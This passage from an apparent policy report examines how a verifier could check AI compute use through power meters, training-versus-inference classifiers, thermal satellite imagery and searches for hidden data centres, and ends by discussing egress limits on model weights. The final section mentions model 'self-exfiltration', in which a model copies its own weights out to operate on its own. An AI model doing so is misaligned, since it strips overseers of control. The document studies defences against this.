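The remaining method uses the pattern of power over time as well as the total energy used. The Verifier records the pattern, or signature, that each type of declared work produces, and later counts the chip-hours that match a recorded signature. Scher and Thiergart propose recording the signatures from the Prover's own chips while an inspector has temporary access to the code. Afterwards the inspector would need only the power readings.

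*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a chip's supply current can reveal undeclared training, using one NVIDIA H200. A sensor clamped around the chip's supply cable recorded the current while the chip generated text, processed prompts or sat idle. A program learned these patterns and raised an alarm when the current stopped matching them. In recordings from a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared inference, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

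This is a strong result, although the chip ran a very small model and the cheating programs were not designed to fool this detector. The method also fails if the reference recordings are wrong. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms, so the Verifier would have had no warning of the fault. A test with known training revealed one kind of faulty reference but not this one, because the detector still recognised ordinary training.

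Even a reliable match shows only that a chip was doing the declared type of work. Baker and colleagues worry that a Prover could complete the declared job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, perhaps by making the job appear to be still running after it had finished. They list this as an open problem. A Prover could also pad the code with unnecessary instructions to make the declared work look larger. They propose that the Verifier check the code for padding, but how to do this reliably is also an open problem.

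Some extra computation has a legitimate purpose. In large training runs, thousands of chips pause together, and the sudden swings in power can endanger the grid. Ardestani and colleagues fill the gaps with meaningless calculations that can draw almost 800 watts per chip and slow the training by less than 3%. A Prover could claim to be running this filler but run something useful instead, so the Verifier would need to check the filler as well as the training.

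### Where to put the meters

All three methods require a meter that covers the chips and as little else as possible. Baker and colleagues note that a few ordinary meters can cover a whole site, but the Verifier then has to subtract the power used by all the other equipment. Maksimov reports in *Information Is Power* that computing equipment of all kinds accounts for 60–95% of a data centre's electricity. Cooling makes up much of the rest and changes with the weather. Meta planned for cooling to use about 10% of the power at each main switchboard, which is more than the 5% a Verifier might be looking for, and demand exceeded the plan for short periods in summer.

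| Position of the meter | What it covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The whole site, including cooling | Misses electricity generated on site |
| Power panel | Several racks (cabinets of servers) | Can't show which rack used the power |
| Rack or server | Chips, other processors, network cards and fans | Built-in readings can be inaccurate |
| Chip | The chip alone | Needs thousands of sensors |

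Meta's measurements show how much a meter's position matters. The power supplies in its racks consistently reported more power than either an oscilloscope or the sensors on the power panels measured. Ardestani and colleagues largely corrected this by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. Chips account for more than 70% of a rack's power, so a rack meter still counts a good deal of power used by other equipment.

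Metering each chip removes most of this error, but Baker and colleagues expect it may require changing the server to fit a sensor between the chip and its power supply. Kimpson's clamp avoided such changes on a chip with a separate supply cable. The Verifier also has to take readings often enough, or at random times, so that the Prover can't slow the chips just before each one. The meters would also need protection against tampering.

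Wherever a meter is placed, it misses power that reaches the chips by another route. ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* describes how xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits at its Colossus site in Tennessee before its full grid connection was ready. A meter on the grid connection would have recorded none of that power. The public learned of the turbines from flights commissioned by civil society groups. Ordinary data centres have generators as well. Maksimov describes an incident in Virginia in which voltage fluctuations made 60 data centres disconnect from the grid and switch to their own supplies.

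Baker and colleagues propose sending inspectors to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the meter readings with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat. This seems workable at a declared site, where a cable carrying several megawatts is hard to disguise, but they haven't tried it.

### Electricity reporting rules

Governments have begun to ask data centres for electricity figures, mainly to plan their grids. As of mid-2026, the United States had no standard, mandatory federal reporting. According to Maksimov, the Energy Information Administration was running a voluntary survey of 196 operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. The agency said it intended to make a national survey mandatory, but no law required it to. In May 2026 NERC, which oversees grid reliability, issued its highest level of alert over data centres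 and urged grid companies to collect detailed information about them, but it cannot compel data centres to comply.

The electricity figures that companies publish are too coarse for compute accounting. Operators tell the utility the most power they might need at a connection, which reveals little about their day-to-day use. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 large operators, which found that only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Most of the largest cloud companies publish a single figure for the whole business, so Amazon's could include its warehouses and grocery stores.

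The European Union requires more, with rules that cover a data centre's total electricity use and its power usage effectiveness, which is the total divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. Nowicka points out that neither figure measures how heavily the chips are used. A site can score well while its chips do very little, and a site with undeclared chips could score as well as one that declares them all. She proposes that operators of large AI clusters also report average chip utilisation and computing per megawatt-hour every quarter, with outside verification.

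Those figures would help a Verifier choose realistic values for *U* and *e*. But the operator would supply them, and a Prover planning to cheat would benefit from reporting low efficiency, because the declared work would then appear to account for more chip-hours and electricity than it really used.

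## Telling training from other work by the pattern of power use

The way a site's power use rises and falls from second to second sometimes reveals whether its chips were training a model or answering users' questions (inference), which its total electricity use doesn't reveal. This would help a Verifier enforce a rule that limits training but allows inference.

### Why training makes power swing

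In each iteration of a large training run, every chip works on its own share of the data. It computes the model's output (the forward pass) and then works out how each weight should change to reduce the errors (the backward pass). The chips then exchange and combine these results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. No chip can start the next iteration until the slowest has finished.

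Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a GPU can run near its maximum rated power while it computes and near idle power while it exchanges results. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, their swings add up instead of averaging out. Power also drops when the chips pause to save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure.

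In 2024, Meta reported power swings of tens of megawatts from training its Llama 3 models. Choukse and colleagues published a production trace from racks of H100s, in which most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) studied a trace adapted from published measurements, in which the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart. They estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. For 100,000 H100s, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts.

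Inference usually has no such shared rhythm. Users' requests arrive at different times, and the software adds new requests and removes finished ones at every step. Over a whole site, the resulting variations in power use largely average out, so the load follows user demand. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference "does not create similar electrical patterns". Exceptions include a large batch of stored prompts that many chips process in step.

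### Classifying work from a signal

Workload classification uses outside measurements to infer what kind of work chips are doing. The Verifier records examples of known work and labels each as training, inference or something else. A program then learns which features of the signal distinguish them, such as how strongly the power varies at each frequency. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggested that cloud providers could do this with technical data from their own machines. It cited classifiers that could identify with 95% accuracy which of ten model architectures a job used.

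To capture a repeating pattern of power use, a meter normally needs at least two readings per cycle, so a once-a-second rhythm requires at least two readings a second. A meter that reports the average over each second will also miss that rhythm, because the highs and lows cancel out. The power supplies in Meta's racks average over one second and log a value every few seconds, according to Ardestani and colleagues. Those logs are good enough for managing power but too slow to capture a one-second rhythm.

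Researchers have tried to tell training from other work using measurements taken at three distances from the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the counters built into NVIDIA's GPUs, whose readings include power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They took readings once a second during training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

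For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights. Power dips briefly during this step, probably because memory speed limits it. Inference doesn't include this update. The sensor took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only 38,000 a second.

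The most practical place for a meter is the site's power supply, where the Verifier needs no access to the servers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data because companies keep measurements of whole sites private. To simulate training, they adapted a model of power use from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). They wrote their own model of inference, which has weaker support because they haven't checked it against real traces.

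The program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists, allowing for slow changes because iterations take longer when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

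| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring point | Counters inside the chip | Power cables of one chip | Whole site, simulated |
| Readings per second | 1 | About 10 million | 20 |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 five-second recordings | Simulated five-minute traces |
| Result without disguise | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training found, with 1% false alarms |
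| Training found under the hardest disguise | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added test | 27% of five-minute periods |

These are good results, but small error rates matter at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. At a site with 100,000 chips all running inference, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at any moment. A Verifier would therefore have to look for thousands of chips that stay flagged together for days.

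The site-level result also depends on the length of an iteration. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second and searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Some real runs are slower, with periods of up to ten seconds according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion*. The search would miss these runs unless it detected faster variations within each iteration. The Verifier could search lower frequencies by analysing longer pieces of the power recording, but the researchers haven't measured how well this works.

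### Attempts to deceive the classifier

All three groups tried to disguise training. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on them. They slowed the chip's clock, added idle time, alternated training with other work and imitated cryptocurrency mining. The original classifier missed some of these disguises completely. After retraining, it detected every disguise it had been trained on and most of those it hadn't.

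In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier. One program trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Such methods escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After learning from similar disguises, the classifier still detected only 43–87% of the training hidden by one it had not seen.

Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty it could be normal, because each side would probably insist on examining any software that could be used to accuse it of cheating. Even without permission to examine the software, a state could have its intelligence agency steal it.

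Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. One argument is that this sets a limit no disguise can remove. The argument is weakened by the fact that the Verifier doesn't know how much text the chip processed. A chip that trains on a third as much text can use the same energy as one doing inference. The limit therefore makes hidden training slower but doesn't necessarily make it visible.

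A more basic weakness of the chip's counters is that an operator who controls the software can report false values. This matters less when a cloud provider monitors a customer, because the customer doesn't control the machine. When the chips' owner is the one being monitored, the scheme needs tamper-resistant counters that sign their readings. A current sensor owned by the Verifier avoids this problem but requires physical access.

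Gargiulo and Kulp's most effective disguise used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They hid the brief update in a long stream of inference, where it took up only about 1% of the recording. An extra test for the dip in power raised detection from 48–88% to at least 98%, but they designed that test for this disguise, so it may be less effective against a new one. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

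Of eight strategies for hiding training from the site meter, only drastically varying the amount of work in each iteration hid most of it. The strongest form of this strategy escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods. But training runs last much longer than five minutes, and over a full day, monitoring at the meter detected 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day.

The disguise also made learning less efficient. In a test with a very small model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for a large model, a 90-day run would take about 174 days on the same chips. A state that badly wanted the model might accept the delay, but it would have to hide the run for almost twice as long.

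### Smoothing for the grid

Power companies want to eliminate these swings for reasons unrelated to oversight. In January 2019, a swing of about 200 megawatts at a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the connected grid. Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could produce much larger swings. Regular swings are especially dangerous if their frequency matches one at which generators or long power lines naturally oscillate.

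Operators can smooth the load in several ways:

- **Dummy work.** Microsoft's Firefly software starts meaningless calculations when a GPU's activity falls, and slows training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar method.
- **Chip features.** According to NVIDIA, operators can limit how fast a GB200's power rises or falls and set a minimum power level.
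- **Batteries.** Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that puts a battery and filter between a rack and the rest of the site. When the rack's power fell by 80% almost instantly, the grid received a gradual decline over tens of seconds.
- **Staggered starts.** *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying some jobs by a few seconds so that their swings partly cancel.

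Ardestani and colleagues report that the filler-calculation software mentioned earlier, used at Meta's 150-megawatt site, "completely mitigated" the power pulses on a region-scale training cluster. An honest operator who protects the grid may therefore erase the evidence that a Verifier is looking for. The Verifier can still treat a strong rhythm as evidence of synchronised work, but can no longer take its absence as evidence that a site isn't training.

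Partial smoothing is less of a problem. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* (2026) shows that if the smoothing acts as a simple linear filter, the load still repeats at the same frequency, only more weakly. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a filter that removed half the signal near the training frequency reduced detection by at most two percentage points. One that removed 90–100% could reduce detection to between 45% and 63%. The program also detected every run when the simulated operator raised power during the quiet phases. This seems to conflict with Meta's result, but a fast meter and a sensitive program may still detect pulses that are no longer visible on a chart. Testing this would require installing such a meter at a smoothed site.

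The Verifier can counter a battery by placing the meter between the battery and the chips. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Dummy work is harder to counter because it evens out the chip's own power use. The Verifier could ask the Prover to switch off the dummy work for an inspection, but with any warning, the Prover would switch off the hidden training too.

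### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks, combines training and inference. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is training.

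Suppose a reinforcement learning run spends 80% of its chip-hours generating attempts and 20% updating weights. A perfect classifier would label 80% of the run as inference. If a rule capped the chip-hours used for training, the Verifier would count only a fifth of what the run used. The operator can also generate attempts on one group of chips and update the weights on another. The first group would do the same kind of work as a chatbot service, and the Verifier could not tell from power readings whether the answers went to users or back into training.

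In the closest experiments, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training by mixing it with up to 20 times as much inference. The previous round's classifier detected only about half of these disguises, but one trained on other disguises detected 87–100%. Kimpson's current sensor also detected short periods of training between periods of inference. These results suggest that a Verifier could often identify the chips that update the weights, but they don't help it identify the chips that only generate attempts.

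A site meter may have more trouble with reinforcement learning, because generation can last for minutes and chips can finish at different times. Kimpson and colleagues excluded training without synchronised iterations from their study. Scher and Thiergart focused on the initial large training run, and noted that future agreements may need to cover inference and later training. An agreement would probably have to count the inference that feeds reinforcement learning, and the Verifier would need records of where the outputs went.

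### Can classification work against a state?

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that classifying chips' work from power and similar measurements was "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. They considered limits on communication between chips more promising. In their 2025 RAND paper, Baker and colleagues included power sensors in one of six possible layers of verification, but listed predicting a workload's power use as an open problem. They expected that a state could get around such devices until research had progressed substantially.

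The 2026 experiments are part of that progress. They give good reason to monitor cloud customers and companies that want to avoid large efficiency losses. They don't overturn either judgement about states, because the real measurements covered at most eight chips in one server and the site-level results were simulated.

Scher and Thiergart expect temporary access to the Prover's code to help, because the Verifier could then record the power signatures described earlier and label them correctly. To go undetected, hidden training would have to imitate the power signature of one particular job, not just avoid looking like training.

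Kimpson found that general classifiers can transfer badly even between similar set-ups. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two such classifiers, one trained on ordinary recordings and the other also on disguised training. Kimpson tried both on recordings from an H200 running a different model. The first completely missed a training program that shared the chip with inference. The second caught it but also labelled all the honest prompt processing as training. The two studies used different workloads and sampled and filtered the signal differently, which may explain part of the poor transfer. Kimpson's own detector, which learned only from the declared work on that chip, also caught the program.

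However, one short visit wouldn't be enough. When Kimpson used a few minutes from a single day as the reference, the check flagged 29% of the same honest work on other days. When the reference left out prompt processing, the check flagged all of it. Inspectors would therefore have to record every declared job over several days and make sure that the Prover wasn't secretly training while they recorded. They would probably also have to return whenever the operator introduced a new model or substantially changed its software. An alarm would show only that the work differed from the recordings, so the Verifier would still have to find out whether the cause was hidden training or an innocent change.

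## Heat seen from satellites

Heat is one of the few kinds of physical evidence that a Verifier could collect about a site its owner hasn't declared, because photographing a roof from orbit doesn't require permission. An inspector does need the owner's permission for other measurements, such as clamping a sensor around a chip's power cable.

### Where 100 megawatts goes

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts of electricity has to shed about 100 megawatts of heat. Computing stores almost no energy, so nearly all the electricity turns into heat, including what powers the fans and pumps. A site that makes its own electricity with simple gas turbines sheds even more, because the turbines lose over half of their fuel's energy as heat.

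*What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, describes how heat usually leaves a data center. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and passes it to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. The heat then leaves through an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over hot coils, or through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates.

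Suppose evaporation removed all the heat. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, and the site sheds 100 million joules every second, so it would need

100 million ÷ 2.4 million ≈ 42 kilograms of water per second.

That is about 3,600 tonnes of water a day, or nearly one and a half Olympic swimming pools. Removing the heat with fans that warm air by 10 °C would take about 10 tonnes of air per second. Removing it with river water warmed by the same amount would take about 2.4 tonnes of water per second.

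The operator can choose between these routes and store some heat in a tank for a few hours. Chips can't run for weeks without shedding heat, though, so heat is one-sided evidence, like electricity. But no satellite measures all of the heat.

### What a thermal camera records

A thermal camera doesn't measure watts; it records how brightly surfaces glow in infrared, and software converts that brightness into temperatures. The reading also depends on the material, because bare metal emits much less infrared than paint at the same temperature.

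Most of a data centre's heat never reaches a satellite's camera as infrared. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues found an average capacity of about 1,600 watts per square metre of floor across 403 large sites (*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, 2026). At that density, a 100-megawatt site has about 62,500 square metres of floor. If it all lies under one flat roof, and the roof is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, each square metre emits about 60 extra watts of infrared, for a total of less than 4 megawatts. The remaining heat, more than 96 megawatts, leaves in warm air or water vapour, and the Verifier has to infer it from assumptions about the wind, the roof's insulation and the type of cooling. Cooling towers are especially misleading, because evaporation can remove many megawatts while the equipment stays close to air temperature.

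Night images are easier to interpret because the noon sun can deliver about 1,000 watts to each square metre of roof, far more than the 60 watts the Verifier is looking for.

Landsat, a US government programme, is the best-known public source of thermal images, and its data is free. Its two current satellites each pass over a site every 16 days, and their thermal sensors have pixels about 100 metres wide. The average site in Guidi and colleagues' study had a capacity of 39.9 megawatts, which implies about 25,000 square metres of floor. If that floor were all on one storey, it would cover about two and a half Landsat pixels. Landsat images from early 2022 show a data centre in Atlanta hotter than its surroundings, but many large roofs are also hotter than their surroundings in the sun.

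The British company SatVu sells images with 3.5-metre pixels, so the same building would fill about 2,000 of them, enough to distinguish one group of chillers from another. But supply has been unreliable. SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, launched in June 2023 and failed that December, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). HotSat-2 didn't launch until 30 March 2026, so a Verifier who depended on SatVu would have gone more than two years without a new image.

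The World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite: HOTSAT-2* lists an equator crossing at noon local time, which puts the satellite's other crossing around midnight. SatVu released the first images from HotSat-3 in December 2026, as SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reports. The company plans ten satellites that could revisit a site up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*. A competitor, Hydrosat (2026), has announced a constellation with daily coverage.

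Cloud blocks infrared, and adding more satellites won't solve that. In a cloudy region, 20 passes a day might still produce no usable image for a week. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales pitch to investors, promises oversight "regardless of weather", which an infrared camera can't deliver.

### The Rockdale image

On 16 December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards stand out, and SatVu says the image shows which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. This is plausible because a transformer warms up when it carries current and a chiller warms up when it removes heat. In an ordinary photograph, this equipment can look the same whether or not it is running.

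Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says HotSat-1 most likely took the image in 2023, since the satellite failed that December and had no replacement yet. SatVu nevertheless described the image as showing "near-real-time activity". The image is good evidence that the camera can tell running equipment from idle equipment, but it is no evidence that a Verifier would find out quickly. SatVu also gave no estimate of the site's power in megawatts, so nobody can compare the image with a meter reading.

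HotSat-2 has since provided better evidence of speed. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), it photographed a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude oil.

Space.com suggests that the Rockdale site is probably the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 megawatts. Bitcoin mining chips are designed to repeat one calculation and can't train a language model, but 700 megawatts of mining produces as much heat as 700 megawatts of AI training. A Prover could therefore declare a Bitcoin mine and fill it with GPUs, and the total heat wouldn't reveal them. The cooling equipment might, because mines use different hardware and cooling from other data centres, as Guidi and colleagues note.

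Drones can take similar images from much closer. The company SynMax reports in *Beyond the Visual* that it found a 52-megawatt unit in Red Oak, Texas, running on 21 January 2026, when an industry database still listed it as under construction. For *'A different set of rules'*, Floodlight used a drone to show which gas turbines were running at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Tennessee. Drones are a cheap option for a regulator in its own country, with SynMax charging $1,000 for a thermal drone visit, but a rival state would probably shoot them down.

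### Estimating capacity from cooling equipment

Ordinary daylight images can't show heat, but they do show the equipment that removes it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute uses this equipment to estimate a data centre's size. Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove:

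IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power of the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. To get the peak power of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies the result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. This is one of several cases where someone can compare an estimate with other evidence:

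| Site | Estimate from cooling | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha | 210.5 MW of cooling | About 212 MW, from a permit |
| xAI, Colossus 1 | About 200–500 MW | 300 MW, published |
| xAI, Colossus 2, June 2026 | About 850 MW of IT power | At least about 830 MW, based on a company filing |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | 1.5 GW | Unrealistic for a building of that size |

The Fairwater error came from mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The Colossus 1 range comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which relies on Epoch AI's calculations. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's project, so the two organisations' results are not independent. The Colossus 2 comparison, from Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer*, is encouraging, but the analysts already had the filing when they published their estimate.

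According to the product specifications, a unit's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch AI had a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of it. That range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data.

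An uncertainty factor of 1.4 is small enough to rank the world's data centres but much too large for compute accounting. If a Verifier estimates that a site uses 150 megawatts, the true figure could easily be between 107 and 210. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Meta's GB200 site, the site could have between about 60,000 and 117,000 chips. The Verifier can narrow the range by combining sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

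Estimating computing capacity from power adds another error, because the Verifier also has to know which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 megawatts for the xAI site as of August 2026. Horinger has 18% as much power, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7% as much computing capacity, on the assumption that Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt. A Prover who secretly had better chips could do far more computing with the same visible equipment.

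### Checking what owners announce

Cooling equipment is most useful for disproving exaggerated claims about a site's power. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that Epoch AI's analysts found only 350 megawatts of cooling in a satellite image. That was too little to run the 550,000 chips in the announcement at full power, even in winter. This is strong evidence because a site can't shed more heat than its cooling can remove.

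A Prover that violates a treaty will usually understate a site's size. The Verifier would then see more cooling than the declared chips need, but the Prover could say that the extra units were spares or for a later expansion. Some buildings also lack the visible cooling equipment that the model relies on. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

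Images taken over several months show construction more reliably than they show use. The Federation followed a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steel wasn't close to complete until around August. The Federation acknowledges that the developer may have meant something else by "steel structures".

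After construction ends, there is much less to see, though a spinning fan can still show up. A satellite often records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade can leave coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI used such smears to judge that one building at Horinger was operating. This method costs no more than the photograph, but it shows only that some fans were turning at that moment.

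### Does training have a thermal signature?

SatVu tells investors that a data centre's thermal signature "shifts with workload". The signature does change with the total load, but the rapid power swings that help identify training in electricity meter readings are lost before the heat reaches the roof.

If training makes a site's power drop by 50 megawatts for half a second in every iteration, the site produces 25 million joules less heat each time. In a cooling system that holds 500 tonnes of water, that changes the water's temperature by about a hundredth of a degree. The metal, the concrete and the outside air then smooth out the change further, so even a satellite that filmed the roof continuously would record a steady glow.

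Slower changes could be detectable. If the same drop lasted ten minutes and the cooling continued at its old rate, the water could cool by up to 14 °C, although in practice the controls would slow the fans and pumps. A satellite overhead at the right time might detect a long pause after a failure, or the start of a new run. It might also detect a difference between noon and midnight, since demand from users usually falls at night, whereas a long training run continues at full power. But an operator can give idle chips other work at night, and a Bitcoin mine may run steadily around the clock, so a steady load is weak evidence of training.

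Thermal images would be more useful for checking a shutdown. A site that has stopped all computing should have cold chillers and nearly cold transformers, so one image of hot equipment would give inspectors a reason to visit. An image without hot equipment is weaker evidence that the site has shut down, because heat may be leaving by a route the camera can't see.

### The search for hidden sites

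Baker and colleagues treat finding undeclared data centres as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. They list satellite images only as a supplement and rely more on intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and whistleblowers.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is fast progress for a small organisation using public data, but analysts may not yet have located half of the world's AI computing, even though most owners aren't trying to hide it. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI chooses to concentrate on the largest sites and mostly on the United States.

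Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news, company announcements or earlier research, clues that a secretive state would not publish. Its analysts then search satellite images for a large building with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised Amazon's style of building.

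Epoch AI argues that large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling is conspicuous. The Federation warns that finding even very large ones from scratch may not be feasible, because their buildings can look too generic. These views are compatible, since an analyst already looking at the right building will probably recognise it as a data centre, but may not be able to find it without knowing where to look.

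Searching everywhere in detail would be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so a single survey would cost at least $144 million. SatVu's thermal scenes cover 16 square kilometres each, so covering the country would take 600,000 of them. A government with its own satellites could afford to search more, and anyone can narrow the search with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Their 10-metre pixels reveal cleared land and new buildings, and analysts can then buy detailed images of the suspicious places.

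### What it costs to hide the heat

An evader can't reduce the heat without reducing the computing, so every method of hiding the heat either moves it somewhere less noticeable or spreads it out.

Putting the site underground hides its roof, but the site must still release its heat. A 100-megawatt site would have to push about 10 tonnes of air per second through its vents or carry the heat away in water. Excavation is also slow and expensive, and it leaves piles of rock that ordinary satellites can photograph.

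Heat is much harder to detect in water. If a river carrying 1,000 tonnes of water per second absorbed all 100 megawatts, it would warm by only 0.02 °C once the water had mixed, too little for a satellite to detect. A river with a fortieth of that flow would warm by about 1 °C, and even in a large river a warm plume may be visible near the outlet. The evader also has to build by the water and install large pipes. US law regulates hot discharges because they can harm wildlife, but a cheating government could exempt itself. An underwater site would have no roof or chillers to photograph, but it would need cables to the shore, and technicians couldn't easily replace broken chips.

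A district heating network can spread the heat across thousands of homes, but customers want little heat in summer, so the site would need a second outlet for half the year. The site's water may also be too cool for the network unless the operator adds heat pumps, which use more electricity. The heat is easier to disguise beside a steelworks or a power station, which already gives off hundreds of megawatts. The Verifier could compare the total heat with the neighbour's declared output, though the uncertainty in that comparison might exceed the heat of the hidden chips. The evader would depend on the neighbouring plant and have to keep its workers quiet.

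Satellite orbits are predictable, so an operator trying to evade detection could also slow the chips before each pass. Hot equipment takes time to cool, so each slowdown might have to last much longer than the pass. The lost computing would be tolerable with two passes a day, but with 20 the slowdowns could take up much of the day.

Dividing the chips among many small sites is probably the most practical way to evade detection. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, a site with 5,000 chips draws about 9 megawatts, less than a quarter of the average capacity in Guidi and colleagues' sample. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and the Federation notes that small data centres can occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, but the evader would need twenty power connections and twenty sets of staff, any of whom might reveal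 the operation, and would have to train models over much slower links than those inside one building.

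## Capping outbound data to keep model weights from being stolen

A data centre has to send out data, but its operator can cap how much leaves in a given time. This cap, called an egress limit, protects the owner from someone who wants to steal a model's weights, whereas the measurements described so far are for checking whether the owner is telling the truth.

The thief could be an outsider who has hacked the servers, an employee, or the model itself. In its February 2026 risk report, the AI company Anthropic assesses the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its weights out and then operates on its own. A cap works the same way against all three because it doesn't depend on who controls the servers.

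### Greenblatt's proposal

Ryan Greenblatt argued for capping outbound data in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Emails and source code are small enough to upload in seconds, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. An answer of a few hundred words takes up about a kilobyte, and a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. If all outgoing data has to pass through a device that enforces a limit, even a thief with full control of the servers can't send the weights out faster than the limit allows.

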